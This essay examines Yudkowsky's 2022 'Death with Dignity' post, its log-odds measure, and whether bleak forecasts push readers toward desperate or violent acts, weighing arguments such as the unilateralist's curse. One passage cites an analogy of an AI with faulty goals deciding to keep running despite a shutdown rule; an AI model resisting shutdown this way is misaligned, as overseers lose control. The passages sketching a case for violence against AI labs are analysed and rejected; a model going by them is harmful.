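# Does "Death with Dignity" license extreme action? Yudkowsky's 2022 post and how it is misread

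## What the post says and what it means by dignity

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve the alignment problem, which is how to build a powerful AI system that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, and that this failure would kill everyone. Since survival looked out of reach to him, he proposed that people working on the problem aim for the smaller goal of helping humanity "die with dignity".

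Some readers feared that so bleak a message would license desperate acts, including illegal or violent ones, because people who expect everyone to die anyway might be willing to try anything. Yudkowsky argues against such acts in the essay itself, so it is clear what he recommends, but not how a text like this may affect its readers.

Yudkowsky had been warning since about 2005 that powerful AI would end in disaster, according to The New York Times in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). By 2022, MIRI had also tried to solve the technical problem and had little to show for it. The research push that it began in 2017 had "largely failed", a judgement that MIRI repeats in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Yudkowsky wrote the essay after that failure but before MIRI turned to policy and public communication, a change that the update explains.

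### The argument in its own order

Yudkowsky begins by saying that MIRI has not solved alignment. He writes that the schemes of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, are too complicated to work in real life before DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, destroys the world. Chris Olah's research on reading the insides of neural networks will, he says, at best let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. He then imagines management asking what to do about the warning. Nobody knows, because detecting a dangerous plan is different from knowing how to build a system without one. The warning is uncertain and competitors are close behind, so the project goes on.

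In that position, he writes, doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%", and few people can stay motivated by that, so he changes the aim. He ranks several ways the world could end. The worst is that nobody tries to build a warning system. It is slightly better if somebody tries but fails because the data came in a slightly different format and there was no time to adapt. It is better still if managers get a clear warning and go ahead anyway for reasons that sound sensible. Even if someone persuaded DeepMind and Anthropic to stop, he thinks Facebook's researchers would destroy the world about a year later, but humanity would have died with more dignity.

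Yudkowsky then gives what he calls the real subtext. He may be wrong about something fundamental in a way that makes the problem easier. If so, humanity's ability to use that luck will depend on how well it has prepared, and preparing is what earns dignity. Enough dignity might therefore mean not dying at all. He quickly discourages this hope, because when engineers are fundamentally wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes sooner. He advises readers to attach their feelings to dignity, which they can get, rather than to survival, which they probably can't.

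The rest of the post is a series of questions and answers. Yudkowsky says that dignity doesn't mean accepting death. He argues at length that someone with a clever scheme for saving the world should not act as if it will work. He also rejects running through the streets wailing, because it teaches the public to associate a true belief with people who can't control themselves. He rejects lying to keep everyone calm, because if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they lose the means to coordinate. The last question is whether the post is an April Fool's joke.

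### How much of it was a joke

Yudkowsky's answer to the last question pretends that the post is an April Fools' joke, or a preview of what he might need to say if matters ever became so desperate. This confused people, and a MIRI staff member then posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares (later MIRI's president) had read and endorsed. According to the clarification, only the title and the last answer were jokes, and everything between them was Yudkowsky's honest view, with some loose phrasing such as "0%".

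The title was a joke, because neither a high estimate of doom nor a way of coping with that estimate is a strategy. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share the post's outlook or framing. They did not all share its forecast either. In a survey that the same staff member had run a year earlier, the five MIRI respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers can't establish what the institute as a whole believed, but they show that it had no single estimate.

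Yudkowsky's remarks from before the post are better evidence than an endorsement after it, which might be damage control. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, someone asked him how he would redirect researchers if he were dictator. He said he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that preparing for an unknown miracle probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline is the course of events that a person thinks most likely, not the one they hope for. The idea was therefore already complete five months before the April post. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a critical reply to the essay, points to many more uses of the phrase in the conversations that MIRI published in late 2021. In one of them, Yudkowsky mentions drafting a scenario for an "unrealistically dignified" end of the world.

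The content was serious, but the post's date gave readers a reason to doubt that. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a winter solstice gathering, Speyer quoted the definition of dignity and then admitted to not knowing how seriously to take it, or how far Yudkowsky endorsed it.

### The ordinary phrase and Yudkowsky's

Outside this literature, "death with dignity" is a term from the debate over assisted dying. The critique *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* reports that a web search for the phrase returned pages about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. In that debate, dignity means accepting that death is coming and having some say in how it comes. A patient who signs a do-not-resuscitate order, for example, gives up some chance of living longer for the sake of dignity.

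Yudkowsky uses the word in the opposite sense. Asked whether dying with dignity means accepting the certainty of death and not fighting a hopeless battle, he replies "Don't be ridiculous" and asks how that would raise the odds of survival. A defender of the essay pointed out in a later LessWrong discussion that both uses treat dignified conduct as conduct worthy of respect, and that Yudkowsky thinks a civilisation earns respect by making a real effort to survive. Another commenter thought he meant dignity "the way a soldier would" have it, fighting to the end. That is probably right, but a reader who sees only the title will likely take it for resignation.

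### Dignity as log odds

Yudkowsky writes that dignity is measured in humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* divided by (1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each added bit doubles the odds.

| Chance of survival | Log odds (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.96 |
| 0.2% | −8.96 |
| 1% | −6.63 |
| 10% | −3.17 |
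| 50% | 0 |
| 67% | +1.02 |

Going from a 0.1% to a 0.2% chance of success adds a tenth of a percentage point, and going from 50% to 67% adds seventeen points, but each is a gain of about one bit in log odds. Yudkowsky describes this with a "logistic success curve", an S-shaped graph of the chance of success against how well things are going. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. In the flat bottom part, which he calls the basement, a great deal of good work can barely move the probability. In log odds the curve becomes a straight line, so the same work adds the same amount anywhere along it.

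Bits also add up, and ten of them raise a 0.1% chance of survival to slightly more than 50%, which is why Yudkowsky concedes that enough dignity would mean survival. The measure works only if "0%" isn't literal, because doubling zero gives zero. He gave no figure in the essay, and commenters argued over whether he meant one in a thousand or something far smaller. When he first met the reporter from The New York Times, he put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. If humanity's chance of survival is the remaining 0.5%, humanity is about 7.6 bits short of even odds.

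*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* gives a psychological reason for using this measure. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, instead of doing whatever has the best chance. An alignment researcher might lie in bed all day, or take a high-paying tech job and spend the money on pleasure. Ideally, such people would change their psychology, but that rarely works, and changing their beliefs about the odds would mean believing something false. They can instead change their goal from survival to adding bits, without changing their beliefs.

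Speyer suggests that feelings may "underflow", as numbers do in a computer. A computer can round a number too close to zero down to zero, and programmers avoid this by storing the number's logarithm. Similarly, a plan that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% can feel the same as a plan that does nothing, although the first plan doubles the chance.

### The charge of incoherence

A commenter on the essay objected that log odds make an incoherent objective. In the standard theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, an agent assigns a value to each final outcome and picks the option with the highest average value. With only two outcomes, survival and extinction, such an agent picks whatever makes survival most probable. An agent that maximizes log odds assigns a value to the probability of survival instead of the outcome, so its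 choice depends on when it learns things.

Suppose a coin toss will decide whether humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%. Before the toss, the overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But the average of the log odds for the two outcomes is about −8.3 bits, which is worse than the −7.6 bits for a flat 0.5%. The commenter noticed the odd consequence that someone who maximised average log odds might refuse to learn facts about humanity's prospects, since news spreads the possible estimates apart and, at low probabilities, that spread lowers the average.

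Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to betting. A gambler offered a 51% chance of doubling all their money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy should decline if they expect to bet again, even though the bet has a small average gain. A gambler who accepts ten times in a row has about one chance in 800 of still being solvent. It is more sensible to stake a fraction of the bankroll each time, as someone who cares about the logarithm of their wealth would. He wrote that playing for log odds makes sense in the same way if you expect later chances to gain log odds, you don't expect later chances to gain a lump sum of probability, and the game goes on long enough to reach diminishing returns. The long-term aim is plain probability, and dignity is a short-term guide toward it. The commenter found this clarifying and suggested adding it to the essay.

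The reply makes the measure coherent, but only as a rule of thumb. How good a rule it is matters most for gambles. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 1%, and some drastic project has a 50% chance of raising it to 2.2% and a 50% chance of cutting it to 0.1%. The average probability rises to 1.15%, so a person who maximizes probability accepts the gamble. In log odds, success would add 1.2 bits and failure would subtract 3.3. The average therefore falls from about −6.6 to −7.7 bits, and a person who maximizes dignity refuses.

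Which of them is right depends on what comes afterwards. If later work is certain to add ten more bits, refusing the gamble leads to a 91% chance of survival and accepting it to an average of 73%, so refusing is better. If later work will add only two bits, refusing leads to 3.9% and accepting to 4.3%. The break-even point is a little above four bits. In the essay, Yudkowsky forecast that a handful of projects would contribute "a few more bits", that more bad news would follow, and that everyone would then die. Under a forecast like that, his third condition fails, and the betting argument gives no firm reason to refuse the gamble. The case against desperate projects therefore has to rest on doubting the 2.2% rather than on the logarithm.

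The measure also contains no moral rule, such as one against lying, theft or violence. A crime that really added one bit to humanity's log odds of survival would score the same as an honest research paper that added one bit. The misreading starts when a reader keeps this definition and forgets the rest of the essay. Such a reader will judge any act only by whether it raises the odds, and will make that estimate themselves, while alarmed. Yudkowsky adds no exception to the formula to prevent this, but relies on the ordinary sense of "dignity", in which lying and panic are plainly undignified, and on factual claims about what happens when desperate people bet on their own schemes.

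## The post's argument against desperate and unethical schemes

In the essay's question-and-answer section, an imaginary reader announces a clever scheme for saving the world. There are good arguments that it won't work, but the reader says that if those arguments are right, everyone will die anyway, so it makes sense to act as if they are wrong. Yudkowsky disagrees, mostly for practical reasons.

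The reader's reasoning is tempting because it looks like a proof. If the scheme can't work, everybody dies whatever anyone does, so nothing people do in that case matters. If it can work, trying it saves the world. Trying therefore can't make things worse, and the reader can ignore the money spent, the trust lost and perhaps the crime committed, because none of these would matter if everybody died.

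This holds only if humanity has no chance at all without the scheme, and Yudkowsky doesn't believe that, despite the "0%" in the essay. Suppose the chance is 0.5%, as his later remark to the New York Times reporter would imply, and the scheme has one chance in a thousand of saving everyone, but a failed attempt damages everyone else's work. Trying it then raises the overall chance of survival only if the damage reduces that 0.5% by less than about a fifth. If the inventor has overrated the scheme tenfold, the limit falls to about a fiftieth. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a reader who rounds 0.5% down to zero is wrongly ignoring the damage from failure.

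### Why clever schemes rarely work

Yudkowsky's main objection follows from his view that survival would probably start with an unforeseen piece of luck, which people would have to notice and be ready to use. A clever scheme relies on one particular lucky event chosen in advance, which is much less likely than a lucky event of some kind. Someone who plans as if that event had already happened is also badly placed to notice any other.

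The post's argument doesn't rule out long shots. One commenter, trying to distinguish a dignified strategy from a clever scheme, suggested that researchers should prefer ideas that already seem likely to work, or that would work in many different situations. Failing that, an idea should need at most one miracle, and that miracle should be unusually likely. On this reading, people may work on something that will probably fail, as long as they keep believing that it will probably fail. They shouldn't adopt a hopeful belief because the gloomy one seems useless, and then base their plans on it.

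People who assume that an unpleasant fact is false, because they would be doomed if it were true, tend to do the same with the next one. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, there is only a 0.1% chance that the plan fits the real situation. Yudkowsky says that even if there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once, ever. In his experience, people who reason this way don't count how often they have done it.

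The habit doesn't always lead to anything dramatic. A computer science student at MIT commented that the essay had persuaded two of three friends, the student included, not to work on AI. Someone replied that "let's just assume this whole alignment thing isn't real" was an extreme case of what Yudkowsky was criticizing.

He also thinks people should heavily discount their own plans' chances of success. If a plan for an untested and complicated field seems to have a 40% chance of working, he puts its real chance at 0%. If a plan looks certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps 50%. His reasons are that nobody has built such an AI before, nobody can fully test a method before relying on it, the target is small, and some of the forces involved work against the designer. He compares the problem to rocket prototypes and computer security, but expects it to be worse.

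He offers no data for these numbers, and 40% to 0% is a very large correction, but large corrections are reasonable if working ideas are rare. Suppose one idea in a thousand would work, and a competent researcher finds 90% of the working ideas promising but also 10% of the useless ones. An idea that looks promising to this researcher then has slightly under a 1% chance of working. If fear makes the researcher less critical, so that 30% of the useless ideas look promising, the chance falls to 0.3%, though the researcher may feel just as confident as before.

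A failed scheme can also do harm. Yudkowsky says that harebrained schemes are usually harmful because the people who invent them answer objections with "we're all doomed anyways". At the least, he says, the schemes draw resources away from the people who might have been ready for a stroke of luck. In the comments, a reader asked about "Hail Mary" strategies, long shots that people had earlier rejected as too risky, and added that a cornered rat should always fight. Yudkowsky asked whether these strategies had significant downsides if they failed, and wrote that he was much more cheerful about ones that don't "take out the timelines that still had hope in them after all".

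This part of the argument doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's forecast. If humanity's chance of survival is 50% rather than 0.5%, a reckless scheme puts a hundred times as much at risk, so a reader who finds him far too gloomy has even more reason to avoid one. A commenter who reported disagreeing with him about half the time upvoted the essay on roughly the grounds that the attitude gives the best chance if Yudkowsky is right about the danger and does no great harm if he is wrong.

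### Robbing banks and telling lies

Yudkowsky treats ethics separately, using the example of robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. People often object that it would recommend the robbery, but he replies that the robbery would not have good consequences. The robber may get caught. Banks pay more for insurance, people trust each other less, others copy the idea for their own good causes, and the robber's movement gets a bad name.

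Yudkowsky thinks some people see all this without prompting. Others see only the direct result, that some poor people have more money, and treat everything else as an objection to consequentialism. He tells this second group to stop calculating and ask themselves informally whether an act is good or bad. Otherwise, he warns, they will end up like film villains whose grand plan everyone in the audience can see won't work.

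The comments suggest Yudkowsky was right that not everyone finds this obvious. One commenter wrote that they could not see how to conclude in general that robbing banks is immoral, and that one of their most trusted friends might have robbed one.

Yudkowsky claims that lying would make good people's words meaningless. A commenter correctly objected that the words of people who mostly tell the truth still carry information, but Yudkowsky's narrower point holds. If a group has told its supporters for years that things are going well, and then a real opportunity appears that needs everyone's help at once, the group must first persuade people that it was lying before and is telling the truth now.

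Yudkowsky also argues that there might be a debate to have about breaking one's ethics if doing so would really save the world, but that it makes no sense to break them and have everyone die anyway. He calls himself a relatively safe person to be near as the world ends, because he won't do anything extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and he says no such act exists. The promise is conditional, so it depends on his being right about that. He adds that he isn't promising to be nice by anyone else's definition.

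### The exchange over a tiny gain

The reader who had asked about Hail Marys tested that claim. The reader admitted that most of the strategies had serious downsides, but saw some hope in using widespread propaganda to get people to coordinate. The aims included halting computer chip supply chains indefinitely, sanctioning people who research AI capabilities, and setting computing back a few years. Someone asked whether this was plainly a less dignified way to die. The reader answered that dignity exists only in human minds and would not matter once those minds were gone: "Nature grades us upon what happens, not how hard we try."

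Another commenter pointed out that the essay defines dignity by the odds of survival, so the reader and Yudkowsky had the same goal. The reader then said they disagreed over Yudkowsky's assumption that no unethical strategy will work, and argued that if one raised the odds of success by, say, 0.00001, people should adopt it.

When asked how likely these plans were to work, the reader said that the odds were low and that they weren't well calibrated on probabilities under 1%. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan, then, was to do the bad thing and have almost everyone die anyway, even if it worked. He advised the reader to step back and not damage the reputations of the people who were gathering resources and watching for good news. People who think that abandoning their ethics must gain them something, he wrote, only harm the worlds that survive.

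The first half of that reply is weaker than it sounds. An honest research project that adds one part in 100,000 also leaves almost everyone dead, yet Yudkowsky would praise it, since his log-odds measure exists to make such small gains feel worthwhile. So a small gain can't be the objection by itself. The dishonest project is different because its harms are fairly certain and its gain is a guess. A third commenter made a similar point about slowing technology down by means that would make life much worse. Doing that might be worth considering if it secured the whole future, but much less so if it gained three more years.

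Other commenters, defending the essay, gave what I think is the better answer. They said that most people who believe they have found a gain of that size are wrong, and that often the act would lower the odds instead. The reader had just admitted to being unreliable below 1%, and the proposed gain was a thousand times smaller than that. Nobody can tell a gain that small from an equally small loss just by thinking about it.

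The comments contain two examples of how an action meant to reduce the danger from AI could increase it. In the first, which is hypothetical, one person imagined that a third world war might help, because each side would destroy the other's data centres and chip factories. Another replied that governments under that pressure would more likely pour trillions of dollars into a race to build AI first, and everyone would die sooner. The second example is real and involves nothing unethical. A commenter recalled that people in this community helped persuade Elon Musk in 2014 that AI was dangerous. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks, but he also helped create OpenAI, which the commenter said was widely regarded as one of the most damaging moves in the field. If friendly persuasion can backfire like that, there is little reason to expect a secret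 or violent plan to have predictable results.

One sceptic in the same discussion thought that appeals to unintended consequences can be too convenient. People who dislike breaking a moral rule may look for side effects until they find enough bad ones, and then stop looking. The complaint is fair, because the fact that a side effect is unknown doesn't make it more likely to be bad than good. Yudkowsky needs the further claim that desperate schemes go wrong more often than they go unexpectedly right, which he supports with analogies and experience but doesn't demonstrate.

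### Someone who is sure

The argument consists almost entirely of predictions about how schemes of a certain kind usually turn out, so someone who is sure of a plan can accept all of it and still go ahead. They can agree that most such plans fail but say they have checked theirs for the usual mistakes. The post replies that people with bad plans say this too, so it is poor evidence that a plan is sound. But this reply relies on the person seeing their own certainty as another case of a common error, and people who are certain seldom do that.

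Yudkowsky had written about this problem in October 2008, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argues there that humans run on "corrupted hardware" because evolution favoured people who sincerely believed that they should take power for the good of the tribe, and who then used it for themselves. To such people, the belief feels like a plain fact. Yudkowsky therefore proposes that people who care about the tribe should refuse to murder "even for the good of the tribe", which sounds like a contradiction.

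He words it that way on purpose. If the rule forbade murder only when it *seems* to help the tribe, people would answer that in their case it really would help. The rule has to cover what the person believes is a real benefit, because they can't tell it apart from one that only seems real. He still regards this as consequentialism, applied to the choice of how to think rather than to each act.

A week later, in *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky considered the obvious objection that someone who knows about corrupted hardware can include it in the calculation and rob the bank if the answer is still positive. He replied that the same brain does the new calculation, so it may be corrupted too. He compared this person to an unfinished AI whose programmers have told it to shut down if it ever decides to deceive them. The shutdown has to be automatic, because an AI with faulty goals would probably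 conclude, on reflection, that it should keep running. He also observed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always seem to want looser rules, never stricter ones, which is suspicious if they are really correcting for error.

This is a better answer to the person who is sure, because it treats their certainty as part of the problem. Yudkowsky accepts that the rule will sometimes be wrong. He says that some lottery tickets win, but that doesn't mean anyone was justified in buying one. A person has no automatic shutdown, though, so the rule works only if they adopted it before they were tempted and don't reconsider it afterwards.

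The corrupted-hardware argument explains why people should distrust a plan that puts them in charge. It applies less to someone who expects to go to prison for the plan and gain nothing, although such a person may still want to be a hero. For that case, *Ethical Injunctions* gives a separate argument that some kinds of act occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person deciding never considered.

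Both arguments are harder to defend when the stakes are very high. Suppose someone accepts that there is a 99.9% chance that they are mistaken, but acting would save eight billion people if they are right. That is still eight million lives on average, and a consequentialist can't dismiss them just because the mistake is more likely. The injunction is justified only if acting on the mistake also endangers something comparable. In the 2022 essay Yudkowsky claims that it does, since a failed scheme uses up part of whatever chance humanity had left. A consequentialist therefore needs the newer prediction about harm to support the older rule, while someone who refuses to murder regardless of the consequences needs neither.

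In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether he can endorse rules that bind in every possible situation, and he gives a case from the Second World War. Knut Haukelid and three others boarded the Norwegian ferry *Hydro* to sink it and its cargo of heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman found them and let them stay when Haukelid said they were hiding from the Gestapo. Haukelid thought about warning him, decided it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand instead. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky writes that he "can't say a word against it".

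The saboteurs killed civilians to stop a weapon that might have decided the war, so a reader looking for an exception could find one here. But the saboteurs were fighting an occupying power and knew what the ship was carrying. Even so, Yudkowsky notes that Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb even without the sabotage.

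## The worry that hopelessness breeds extreme acts

Yudkowsky's argument against extreme schemes can restrain only readers who absorb it and apply it to themselves. His forecast reaches many other people, and critics have worried about its effect on them. They have complained that he tells people to give up, that the essay demoralises them, and that it pushes some of them towards desperate acts. Anyone can check the first complaint by reading the essay. The other two are opposite predictions about readers, that they will become demoralised and do too little or become desperate and do too much.

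### Giving up and losing heart

In the most prominent hostile comment on the essay, a reader argued that trying to help humanity "die with dignity" was, emotionally, "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds. If humanity survived, the commenter wanted to look back on having aimed for a wonderful future. They doubted they would fight as hard for dignity, and expected the essay to push people towards "ineffective doomerism".

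One reply compared this attitude to that of someone who decides early in life to build a time machine. The person values success so highly that they refuse to notice it isn't going to happen, when they could have been inventing a flying car. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI liked both the essay and the hostile comment. The colleague thought the essay guards against losing sight of reality and the comment guards against losing motivation, so people should try both attitudes and keep whichever works for them.

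The charge of giving up mostly misreads the text. Yudkowsky writes that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity. But he also says he is taking some time off and trying less hard, after burning himself out when the chance of survival looked more like 50%. Some readers understandably saw this as a founder stepping back.

The evidence on whether the essay demoralised readers is all anecdotal, and it is mixed. One commenter had heard from three people who each lost most of a day or more trying to get the essay out of their heads. Another said it brought them to tears. But a third said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. A fourth, based on occasional conversations with newcomers, wouldn't have been surprised if most people who entered the field in the following year did so mainly because of the essay. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection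 of resources for people distressed by the subject, notes that many members of the community published their own emotional strategies after the essay appeared.

### The charge of desperation

Only one critic seems to have complained directly that this essay could lead to violence. *Death and Desperation*, a short LessWrong post, warned that the "Death with Dignity" stance might be creating "a dangerous feeling of desperation" in vulnerable members of the community. Its author argued that people make bad decisions when they feel threatened and see no options. The community also teaches its members to "do something" about problems, which in the author's view is usually good advice but becomes "a war cry" once people think their families are in danger. Bombing an OpenAI data centre might then seem like the only hope, even to someone who thought it would probably fail. The author worried most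 about lonely, anxious or depressed people who feel they have little to lose and dream of saving humanity.

The post got little attention. One reader found it at −3 points after five votes and voted it up because the subject mattered. The author had no solution and suggested only that the community might support such people or give them a way to help others.

The complaint can be put more strongly than it was in the post. People avoid serious crimes partly because they have a future to lose, and a forecast of extinction makes that future look short. A twenty-year prison sentence takes twenty years from someone who expects a normal life, but only three from someone who expects the world to end in three. The forecast also changes the moral question. Most people accept that force can be justified in defence of others if the threat is grave, nothing gentler would stop it, and the force is likely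 to work. If Yudkowsky's forecast is right, the threat could not be graver, and gentler methods will almost certainly fail. That leaves the third condition, which Yudkowsky thinks is not met because he predicts that desperate schemes don't work. A reader who accepts the forecast but rejects that prediction has most of an ordinary argument for violence in defence of others.

Hopelessness could plausibly lead people to extreme acts, but nobody has measured how often it does. People do attack AI companies' leaders. In April 2026, according to a criminal complaint described in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive. But we can't tell from such an attack alone what the attacker had read, or what they would have done without reading it.

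### A more hopeful slogan

The fullest discussion of desperate acts was about a different slogan, "play to your outs". Jeffrey Ladish wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* because he found Yudkowsky's phrase depressing. He thought their strategies were identical and only the mindset differed. A friend knew the new slogan from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will usually lose. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game, however unlikely they are to turn up, and play as if one of them is coming.

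Ladish warned that real life isn't like this, because people first have to find their outs. He suggested looking for new alignment strategies, very talented researchers, or policies that would buy time. He also considered whether his slogan encouraged people to do "crazy or violent things", and answered that it didn't, because most such plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work", for the reasons Yudkowsky gives, and the slogan doesn't justify carrying out bad plans.

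Like Yudkowsky's argument, that answer won't stop someone who is sure of their plan. A commenter also pointed out that if every available plan has a tiny chance of success, someone following the slogan would choose the best one, so what matters is whether the *best* plan is crazy or violent, not whether *most* such plans are bad. The same commenter thought that card games are a misleading guide to how much to sacrifice. Any win in a game beats any loss, so a player should give up anything for a slightly better chance of winning. In life, a drastic act that adds 2% to humanity's chance of survival may be worth a great deal of pain, while one that adds 0.02% may not be.

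Joe Collman, another commenter, made the most important objection, which is that card players know their outs and people trying to save the world don't. What looks like an out may not be one, and there may be many others that nobody has noticed. Someone can think they are playing to their outs while wrecking several they never saw. They can make this mistake without consciously assuming that nobody else has a better idea, just by forgetting to ask. Collman's example was buying time, which some people would count as an out but which invites many bad plans with terrible side effects. Another commenter added that one of a losing player's outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case ordinary careful play is nearly always better than a gamble. The equivalent for AI is that Yudkowsky's forecast may be too gloomy.

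Ladish replied that people trying to increase dignity face the same difficulty, since nobody can win until somebody finds an out. He was more worried that people would not look for good plans at all, and said a leading alignment researcher had become less motivated because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail.

Collman granted this but thought it much easier to come up with a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. If one reckless reader can undo the work of a thousand careful ones, a slogan does more good than harm only if it inspires more than a thousand careful readers for every reckless one. Collman expected Ladish's post to have a good effect on a large majority of readers, but worried about the rest because "it doesn't take many" to do great harm.

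Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but added that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is only partly reassuring, because the group killed more than a dozen people even though it fell far short of its apocalyptic ambitions. An incompetent attack in the name of AI safety could also kill people, and it would discredit everyone else who warns about AI even if it destroyed nothing important.

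Several commenters thought "dignity" was the safer word for these reasons. Collman guessed that Yudkowsky chose it because it suggests caution and deliberation, whereas playing to one's outs suggests abandoning caution. Another commenter thought Ladish's slogan wouldn't have made readers less tempted to break ethical rules, though it might help people in their daily work if they had already absorbed the original essay. Ladish agreed that "dying with dignity" was the better frame for warning people off unethical acts. He was frustrated that anyone needed the warning, and compared it to writing an article about standing up to bullies and having to add that readers shouldn't murder them.

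So most of the people who discussed this danger in detail thought Yudkowsky's use of the word "dignity" protected against it. But the danger comes from his forecast. Ladish's post starts from the same forecast, so changing the slogan would not remove the cause of the desperation.

### The unilateralist's curse

Collman's remark that it doesn't take many can be put mathematically. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take an action that affects them all. Each estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, it happens as soon as one person overestimates its value badly enough, which becomes more likely as the group grows. In the 1850s, for example, many people could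 have released wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought that a few could do little harm, did so in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a drastic act justified, the chance that nobody makes this mistake is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 100 people and a 1% chance each, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

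| Number of people | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each | 0.01% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

A tenfold increase in audience therefore cancels out a warning that makes each reader ten times less likely to go wrong. Small groups are also at risk when the errors are large. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the typical error is as large as the harm, so each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harmful act for a good one. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%.

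Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards acting. It therefore covers a case that Yudkowsky's argument about corrupted hardware fits poorly, a sincere person who expects to gain nothing and go to prison. Even if that person's judgment is as good as anyone else's, being the only one willing to act is evidence that their estimate is too high.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their reasoning with others, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to a law or a vote. Someone who can't consult anyone can imagine how most others able to take the same action would vote. A person planning to attack a data centre could apply this test in secret by asking what most people with the same fear of AI and the same ability to attack would decide. Their restraint so far suggests that most would decide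 against it. The person would have to accept the group's judgment about what to do, but could still hold the same view of the danger.

The percentages in the table are not estimates of the risk from Yudkowsky's essay. Its readers talk to one another and share many assumptions, so their errors aren't independent. This makes it less likely that anyone goes wrong, but more likely that several people do so together. Many people who decide that violence would be justified also never commit any. Most importantly, some readers would have been dangerous anyway, so what matters is how much the essay changes the risk. Suppose 10,000 readers each start with a 0.01% chance of doing something terrible. If the essay doubles that chance, the probability of at least one such act rises from 63% to 86%, and if the essay halves it, the probability falls to 39%. The formula shows why small effects on readers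 matter, but not whether the essay raises or lowers the risk.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. It lists several who did a great deal of good, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the fear of punishment already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, and that Daniel Ellsberg, had he followed it, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War. They add that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures.

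These examples weaken the case for general conformity much more than the case against violence. Tubman rescued people, Ellsberg published documents, and Petrov declined to pass on an alarm. When a commenter on the same post tried to think of technologies that let one person change history, they could think only of weapons for assassinating important people, and in every case that came to mind they would have preferred the victim to live. Another commenter proposed the slogan "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," meaning that people should form their own views and say when they think the group is wrong, but use many people's views to decide on important acts.

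### Speaking plainly to people who may panic

That rule would let Yudkowsky publish his forecast but forbid his readers to act on it violently. But publishing can itself be a unilateral act. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Similarly, if many people privately believe that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, the first to announce it is likely to be the one who worries least about how others will react.

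Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky raises the problem himself through an imaginary questioner, who says that some of his self-proclaimed fans don't seem safe to be around. He answers that he failed to teach them what he knows, and that he would have warned them not to try if he had understood this earlier. The questioner then asks whether it is unwise to speak plainly when "fools may be driven to desperation".

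He gives two reasons for doing so anyway. The first is that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, and it hadn't worked any better than anything else. He writes that no plans were left for other people's panic to disrupt. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, in which he tells desperate people not to damage whatever small chance remains. If a reckless scheme can ruin that chance, so can a panicking reader, and Yudkowsky can't dismiss the danger of panic on the grounds that everything is already lost.

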